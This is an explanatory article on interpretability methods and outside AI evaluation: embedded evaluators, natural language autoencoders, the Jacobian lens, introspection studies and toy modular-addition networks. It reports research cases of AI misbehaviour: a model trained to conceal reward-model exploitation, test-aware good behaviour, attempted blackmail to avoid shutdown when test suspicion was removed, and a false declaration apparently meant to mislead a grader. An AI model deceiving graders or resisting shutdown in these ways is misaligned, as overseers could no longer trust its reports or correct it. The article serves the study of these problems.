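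In September, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. The companies and evaluators then argued over publication. As late as October 5, both companies wanted strict editorial control, according to Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Both companies disputed parts of that account.

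Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators on November 16. The terms below come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's descriptions.

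| Evaluator and host | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with internal systems roughly matching those of the company's own risk assessors | No customer data or legally privileged information |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples from checkpoints of its largest reinforcement learning run, plus training and monitoring records | One training run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, checkpoints and training data | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees tell it |
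| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their raw chains of thought | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers who analyze model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Of the four projects at OpenAI, only Goodfire's has the announced task of reading the model's internals. The others will mostly study what models wrote and did, and the records of how OpenAI trained and monitored them. Access to a checkpoint may mean only the ability to send it prompts. METR's access at Anthropic could extend to activations if the company's risk assessors use them, but this is unclear from the announced terms.

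Critics say OpenAI has fallen short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce will publish which requests for further access OpenAI declined.

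Broader access won't help much if evaluators can't get through the material. Three outside researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They had so much to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they called significantly worse than a human researcher's (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The material was text, which is easier for people to read than weights or activations.

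### Why developers keep the weights

Developers cite misuse and competition as reasons to restrict access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are stronger for weights. Anyone who has them can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't take a release back. A rival could also run the model without having paid to train it. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, citing fear of misuse, and released it nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Today's models can do far more damage, so that outcome is weak evidence about the risk of releasing them.

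Neither concern rules out letting a vetted inspector record activations on the developer's own machines, since the inspector never needs a copy of the weights. But the recordings would reveal some of the model's design, because the residual stream alone shows the number of layers and the width of the vectors. CNA reports that model architecture is off limits to METR at Anthropic, while a shorter CNA article, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists only "certain model architecture details" as something Anthropic may redact. If the stricter account is right, METR could hardly work with raw activations, whereas the looser one would let it study them and leave the details out of its report.

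Other developers publish the weights anyway, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, so researchers can try their tools for reading model internals on those models. Some have also proposed that developers of closed models release small public versions.

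## How far large models can be read today

In 2026, Anthropic researchers published two methods that turn an activation of a commercial model into words. Outsiders can try both methods on open-weight models. People also rely on a model's answers to questions about its own state and on the reasoning it writes before it replies.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation vector | A description of several hundred tokens |
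| Jacobian lens | One activation vector | A ranked list of single tokens |
| Self-report | A question to the model about its own state | The model's answer |
| Written reasoning | An ordinary prompt | Text the model writes before its answer |

### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models as a pair, both starting as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a single activation vector, inserted into its prompt in place of a token's vector, and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the original vector from that description alone. If it succeeds, the description must contain a good deal of the information in the vector.

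The pair's score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $h$ is the original vector, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training to reduce its error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The pairs trained on Claude models reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8, so the reconstructions still missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

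A description can get a high score without being true or even readable, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to guess what a language model would be attending to at the end of each passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that starting from one model's guesses about another introduces unknown biases. They also tested whether the two models had developed a private code. When they reworded the descriptions, reordered them or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

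The method has helped to explain a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found examples with prompts translated into English and responses left in the original language. They could confirm this by reading the data, so the finding didn't depend on the descriptions being right.

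They also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something the model uses. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. In the description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. When the added vector was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. This worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

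### The auditing game

The most demanding test so far used a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained on fabricated documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught the variant to act on 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. An auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the variant, and succeeded if its report established that the variant knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models.

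Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder won between 12% and 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations, and found one that labeled the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea that connected this behaviour to the others.

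The result depended on the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had already located the feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through, the depth they used for their other evaluations, described individual biases but not the reward models behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The autoencoder also didn't help when agents could search the text the model had first trained on, because they often found the fake study almost immediately by searching for "reward model". The method is therefore most valuable when no such documents exist or the auditor can't get them.

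### Invented content

The descriptions often contain false details. The description for the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt, and one for a passage about Korean historical records included a source the passage didn't mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Errors like these, where the topic is right but a detail is wrong, are typical. Claims about themes were accurate more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training may not fix the problem.

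These checks work because a description can be compared with the passage. Descriptions of the model suspecting a test can't be checked this way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether they become more or less common when they should. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing suspicion if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 showed suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. The measure is therefore useful for comparing prompts, but 26% isn't the probability that the model suspects a test.

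The descriptions can also miss a model's suspicion. In a simulated scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, they showed suspicion less often than the model's own written reasoning did. The sample of 50 tokens usually left out the sentence where the model stated its suspicion, and descriptions of the tokens right next to that sentence didn't mention it either. Descriptions that show no suspicion are therefore weak evidence that a model has none.

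Computation is another limit. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so covering a 1,000-token text at one layer would take half a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this impractical for transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens, and they rule out describing every token during a model's training. A linear probe needs almost no computation per token, but someone has to decide in advance what it should detect.

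### The Jacobian lens

The lenses of Pettyjohn and colleagues learn to predict the model's next token from an activation in the middle of the network. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either now or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers compute

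$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final vector at position $t'$ changes in response to a small change in each number in the layer-$\ell$ vector at position $t$. The researchers average these tables over a thousand prompts and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual last step to get a probability for every token.

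The average is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one prompt. Suppose nudging an activation in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in most prompts, and raises the score of "Tuesday" by 5 in one unusual prompt and nowhere else. Averaged over a thousand prompts, the effect on "Tuesday" almost vanishes, while the effect on "spider" remains.

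The community article *J-Space* (2026) compares the Jacobian lens with the older *logit lens* on Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens, which applies the model's last step directly to a middle layer, showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, before its readout shifted to words like "legs". This is a single example, but anyone can repeat it.

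As with a probe, a word in the readout doesn't prove that the model uses the concept. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and swapped the activation's component along the "spider" direction with its component along the "ant" direction. This changed the answer from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, swapping in another concept of the same type. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

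Reading the lens can also show why a model behaves well in a test. In the blackmail scenario, the readout for Sonnet 4.5 included words like "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these words, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. So its suspicion that it was being tested explained part of its good behaviour, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

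### Outside the J-space

At any one position in the middle layers, only about 25 of the lens's token directions are noticeably active. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that can be built from a few such directions the *J-space*. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations but has a large effect on answers that need an unspoken middle step. The researchers built a direction for each middle concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping only the inside part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the outside part. The outside part's effect fell to 6% when they kept it from feeding back into the J-space in later layers.

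But the model also does a lot of processing that the lens doesn't show, or that doesn't depend on what the lens shows. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

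In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. The model has to track line length to break its own lines in the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

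An auditor who relied on the lens would miss a harmful habit that worked like the line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could make a misaligned behaviour so routine that it bypasses the J-space, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to keep a model safe.

The output format also limits what can be read. Each direction stands for a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some later ones don't make sense to the researchers.

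### What models report about their own states

Asking a model about its internal states takes far less work than inspecting them, but it's hard to tell a correct answer from a plausible one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) created the internal state himself so that he would know the correct answer. He recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a comparison text, and added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

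Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at the best layer and strength, and other Claude models did so less often. Ferrara (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that the production models raised no false alarms in a hundred trials without an injection, so their scores did not come from always claiming to notice something.

Lindsey requires more of a model's self-report than accuracy. A model might correctly describe itself as a transformer only because its training text did, so the report must also change when the model's internal state changes. That state must influence the report internally, because a model that keeps writing about shouting could infer the injected concept by rereading its own words. Opus 4.1 passed this test because it reported the injection before it had written anything revealing. Finally, the model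 must represent that it has the thought, rather than merely be pushed towards a word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this, from the yes-or-no form of the question. He also warns that the rest of a successful report, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense", may be made up.

The Jacobian lens partly explains what models can report. When Gurnee and colleagues injected directions taken from the lens, the model named the concept in most trials. They also split ordinary concept vectors into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and injected each separately. The part inside worked almost as well as the lens directions, while the part outside led to few reports even at several times the strength. If that holds generally, asking a model about its own states reveals little beyond what the lens already shows.

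Ferrara tested whether open-weight models can detect changes in their own computation. He altered one internal component at a time, such as a point in the residual stream, an attention head or a sparse-autoencoder feature, and asked the model whether anything in its computation had changed. In the comparison runs, he asked the same questions without altering anything. He took over 78,000 measurements across eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. None of the models did better than chance, and their combined AUROC in the main comparison was 0.5007.

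A linear probe on the same activations detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the information was there to report. A model trained to report such changes scored almost perfectly on changes it had not seen before. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence tended to be lower when Ferrara had altered something (AUROC 0.647).

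Ferrara's results don't contradict Lindsey's, because Lindsey tested commercial models that were probably much larger. He also injected meaningful concepts and picked the setting that worked best. Ferrara concludes that people overseeing a model should check its activations rather than trust its answers. The success rate for Opus 4.1 supports this advice, since a method that misses four out of five injected thoughts is too unreliable to offer reassurance.

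### Written reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is output, like the answer, but it can be informative because the model sometimes needs it to reach the answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many steps it can work through before the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result later. Gurnee and colleagues saw this when they removed the strongest J-space directions from Sonnet 4.5. Its score on school maths problems dropped much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. In such cases the answer depends partly on the written steps, so reading them shows part of the real calculation.

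A model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. Comparing the two conditions shows that the formula mattered, without relying on any interpretability tool. The effect is fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

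In a less clear case from the same paper, a training task told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and added a variable falsely declaring that it hadn't. Its output contained no reasoning about who would check the work, but the autoencoder's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader. Such descriptions can be wrong, so the motive for the false declaration is uncertain.

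Sometimes a model reasons correctly in writing but still gives the wrong answer. Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave 48 as the answer to a maths problem even though its written calculations kept arriving at 24. Researchers suspected that it had memorized problems with wrong answers.

Companies now use models' written reasoning to monitor them, so it matters whether that reasoning stays informative from one model to the next. *Monitorability* is how well a person or automated system can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

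### Whether models get harder to read as they grow

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) made an early attempt to measure this in image models, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed people some images that strongly activated a unit in a network and some that barely did, then asked which of two new images would activate the unit more. Across nine models and over 130,000 responses, participants did no better on larger models or on models trained on more data. None of the newer models was easier to read than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), from almost a decade earlier. However, the study covered only single units, not directions that combine many of them.

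Pettyjohn and colleagues tested whether lens training could run on a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which is a different question. Earlier trained lenses had only covered models of up to 20 billion parameters. To go further, the researchers replaced each lens's full matrix with the product of two narrow ones, so that a lens for vectors of width $d$ needs

$$2dr + d$$

numbers. Here $r$ is the width of the narrow matrices, which they recommend setting to 64. For the 405B model that comes to about 2.1 million numbers per lens, less than 1% of a full one. On GPT-2 small, a narrow lens picked the same top token as a full one 89% of the time in the last layer but only 57% of the time in the first. They trained those lenses for 1,000 steps, so the eight steps they ran on the 405B model don't show whether it is easier or harder to read than a small one.

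Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained a linear probe on middle-layer activations to predict how badly a model would do on each next token. Much of this can be predicted from the model's output alone, because a model that spreads its probability over many tokens is more likely to be wrong. He therefore calculated how much the probe still correlated with errors after controlling for the model's highest output probability and the length of the activation vector. For the smallest GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, these controls removed an average of 60% of the correlation.

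The remaining signal didn't decline steadily with size. Llama with 1 billion parameters kept a clear signal, but the 3-billion and 8-billion versions lost it. The Pythia models, which share a single training recipe, did not follow this pattern. The versions with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, close to noise, at both 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Six other Pythia configurations, including one with 2.8 billion parameters, scored between 0.21 and 0.38. The 1.4-billion-parameter version had the signal early in training but lost it as its predictions improved.

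This suggests that a model's shape and training can matter more than its size, and that a developer could choose a design that is easier to monitor. But the study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its controlled comparison covers only small models. It also measures whether a simple formula can detect likely mistakes, so a model could score well even if the rest of its activations remained unexplained.

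Results from the two Anthropic methods don't show larger models becoming harder to read either. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less accurately than the autoencoders for the smaller Haiku models did, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the autoencoders had different training budgets, so this isn't a fair comparison of model sizes. Jacobian-lens swaps worked more often on Sonnet and Opus than on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how the J-space changes with size, because they mainly studied large production models.

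Tracing a computation seems to get harder as models grow, since Tigges and colleagues found that larger Pythia models used more components for the same algorithm. How far a large model can be read depends on what someone wants to read. None of these studies uses the same question, budget and check across models from small to frontier. Researchers have come closer to such a comparison with models trained to be readable, which a later section covers.

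### The goal for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

The auditing game is the closest published measure of progress towards this goal. The agents found a planted problem in 12% to 15% of attempts, using a layer that earlier research had pointed to. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 75% of the time, since $1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 0.75$. But someone would still have to pick the right report out of the ten. The success rate on one planted problem also can't be used to estimate what share of a real model's problems the agents would find, because nobody has a list of those problems.

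Results on real faults are more encouraging. Anthropic's researchers used the descriptions to help trace the Russian replies to their source, and used both methods in safety audits of commercial models. Interpretability can already help detect some problems, but detecting most of them reliably would also require confidence that a model has no problem when a method finds none, and neither method provides that yet.

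In his own essay, Amodei gave reasons to expect a longer wait. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers had found about 30 million in a medium-sized model, which would be at most 3% of the total if he was right. He bet strongly that interpretability would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), doubted that the field was on course for methods reliable enough to rule out deception in a highly capable model. One reason he gave is that the tools miss things, so finding no deception doesn't show that there is none. In the blackmail scenario, for example, the descriptions omitted a suspicion that the model had written down a few tokens away. Nanda still wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several.

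## Tiny trained networks and what full understanding has taken

Two years before he wrote that essay, Nanda led the work behind one of the most complete explanations of a trained network. The network does modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, where three hours after 11 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the numbers wrap at 113 instead of 12, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. Later work found networks that solve the same problem differently. ARC has since proposed a stricter definition of an explanation, and nobody has yet met it for a network with 432 parameters.

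### Adding on a circle

Nanda and colleagues' network is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 parameters in total. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right, but it did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

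The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. For a frequency $k$, which is a whole number, the number $a$ gets the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network looks up the cosine and sine of this angle for both $a$ and $b$. Its attention and feed-forward parts combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. If $A$ and $B$ are the two angles, they do this with identities from school trigonometry:

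$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B \qquad \sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

The output weights then give each candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of frequency $k$. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so every term peaks at the right answer.

The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With 14 alone, the right answer would get a cosine of 1 and an answer that is off by 8 would get 0.998, so a little noise could make the wrong answer score higher. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

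Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the network's *loss*, which grows as the network gives the right answer less probability, by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much higher, but keeping only the five lowered it by 70%. The neurons also feed the output through just ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. With those ten deleted, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability.

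Knowing the algorithm let the team watch it form, and almost none of that process was visible from accuracy alone. They went back through training and measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized its training pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes, the circular mechanism grew while performance on new pairs barely moved. Weight decay then removed what the network had memorized, and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

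The explanation took a lot of manual work, and the measurements apply only to this task. The other 79 neurons fit their formulas less well. The team could say that the mechanism was forming but could not predict when the jump would come.

### Clocks and pizzas

The algorithm above became known as the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition that wraps at 59 and found a second algorithm. They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with a version whose attention always weights every token equally. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, so someone who looked only at the stored vectors could easily mistake one network for the other.

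The Clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this, but not when it is constant. The version with constant attention instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and works out which line through the centre the midpoint lies on. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 2. So does the midpoint of 12 and 4, whose sum wraps to 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9, whose sum also wraps to 4, lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. The line through 2 and 8 therefore stands for the answer 4. The points nearest to each such line form two opposite slices of the circle, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza.

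The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but they sit on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is also the centre, and their sum is 12. The algorithm's scores include this weakness as an extra factor:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx |\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The factor shrinks towards zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. The network compensates by running the pizza algorithm on several circles with different frequencies, so a pair opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of answers right. It got 91.4% right with three circles and 100% with six.

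The extra factor also makes it possible to tell the algorithms apart from their outputs, because the Pizza's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are and the Clock's doesn't. With only one circle left in place, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores. The Clock formula explained 75%, which might have seemed like a good fit if nobody had thought of the Pizza.

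Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention ranging from constant to normal. Networks with attention closer to normal learned the Clock, while those with attention closer to constant learned the Pizza. The switch was sharp, and it came closer to normal attention in wider networks. Some networks with intermediate attention seem to use a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others.

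Most of the networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Others laid the numbers out along a line or on a curve in three dimensions, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. They deliberately varied the strength of attention, so the 34% doesn't apply to ordinary transformers. Even so, the claim that "modular addition is solved" holds only for particular networks, not for the task in general.

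Later researchers have looked for what the solutions share. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from several partial clues. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and only the correct answer fits them all, as in the example with an answer that is off by 8. This may well be the better description of what the networks have in common, but predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong still requires knowing whether it is a Clock or a Pizza.

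*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the Clock analysis to other operations, such as combining permutations. Multiplication that wraps at 113 looked harder, because the sines and cosines that work for addition gave a dense mixture of all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that those sines and cosines were the wrong ones for multiplication. When numbers wrap at a prime, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed base, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. If numbers wrap at 7 and the base is 3, for example, then 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. When the numbers were rearranged by exponent, the network's vectors became simple and showed that it was again adding on a circle.

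### Deducing accuracy from the weights

Nanda and colleagues tested their account by running the network, intact or altered, and measuring its loss. ARC set a harder task in January 2026 when it published AlgZoo, a collection of four families of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. To explain why one of these networks does well, a researcher has to calculate its accuracy by deduction from its weights, which is called a *mechanistic estimate*.

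The alternative is sampling, in which someone runs the network on random inputs and counts the correct answers. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a network whose average output over all $2^n$ possible inputs is 0, as a crude analysis suggests. Someone then tries a hundred inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampler would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator should estimate $100/2^n$, because it has found nothing in the network's structure that connects those hundred inputs with the rest. If the output is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and the estimator may estimate 1 only once it has that explanation.

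"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher gives his personal view of the rule for being mechanistic, which he describes as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to parts of the network. If two neurons rise and fall together on a hundred inputs, one can't assume that they do so in general.

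A stricter option would be to require a proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses work by Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others, who proved lower limits on the accuracy of a small transformer. Checking every input gives the best limit but the longest proof. Shorter proofs use more of the network's structure and give weaker limits, since a proof must allow for the worst case wherever parts of the network might interact. ARC instead assumes that parts are unrelated until someone points out a relation, just as one would guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. On the same transformer, this gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits were, but such an estimate can be wrong if nobody has noticed some relevant structure.

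ARC judges a mechanistic estimate in two ways. The more practical is its *mean squared error* for a given amount of computation, compared with sampling. If a network's true accuracy is $p$, the expected squared error from $n$ random samples is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

For a network with an accuracy of 95.3%, estimating that accuracy from 10,000 samples gives an expected squared error of about 0.0000045, or a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate that uses the same amount of computation must be at least as accurate. ARC conjectures that such an estimate always exists, given a suitable explanation of the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, the full version of the principle requires the estimator to handle randomly chosen questions about the network.

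### Surprise accounting

ARC's other measure, *surprise accounting*, is a test of whether an explanation amounts to full understanding. It counts surprise in bits. A fact that had one chance in two of being true carries one bit of surprise, and a fact with one chance in 1,024 carries ten. The rule is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

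The surprise of the explanation is the number of things in it that worked out for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who knows the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. A final gate joins its two halves.

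| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also match up in a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also has an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE three times in four on random inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR removes more than half of the surprise and takes only one bit to state. The pattern of NOTs hardly helps by itself, but together with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it shows that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other. The final OR therefore always outputs TRUE.

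The number of bits depends on what else could have been there. Identifying the OR gate takes one bit if AND and OR were the only options and equally likely, and two bits if there were four equally likely kinds of gate. There is no agreed way to choose the alternatives for a trained network, so two careful people could get different totals.

An explanation gives full understanding, in ARC's sense, when its total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks would be ten bits of optimization. Training does far more, but no more than the number of bits in the weights. By this standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation if the network has memorized a list of unrelated facts and no other account of them has a lower total surprise.

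### Ten parameters

ARC has spent the longest on the family of networks that find the position of the second largest number in a list. The smallest one discussed in detail takes two numbers, so the second largest is just the smaller. It has two hidden neurons, which it updates by the same rule as the 432-parameter network, and 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 parameters. ARC also built a version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. Its two neurons, $u$ and $v$, start at 0. When a number $x$ comes in, both update from their old values:

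$$u \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(v - u + x) \qquad v \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(u - v - x)$$

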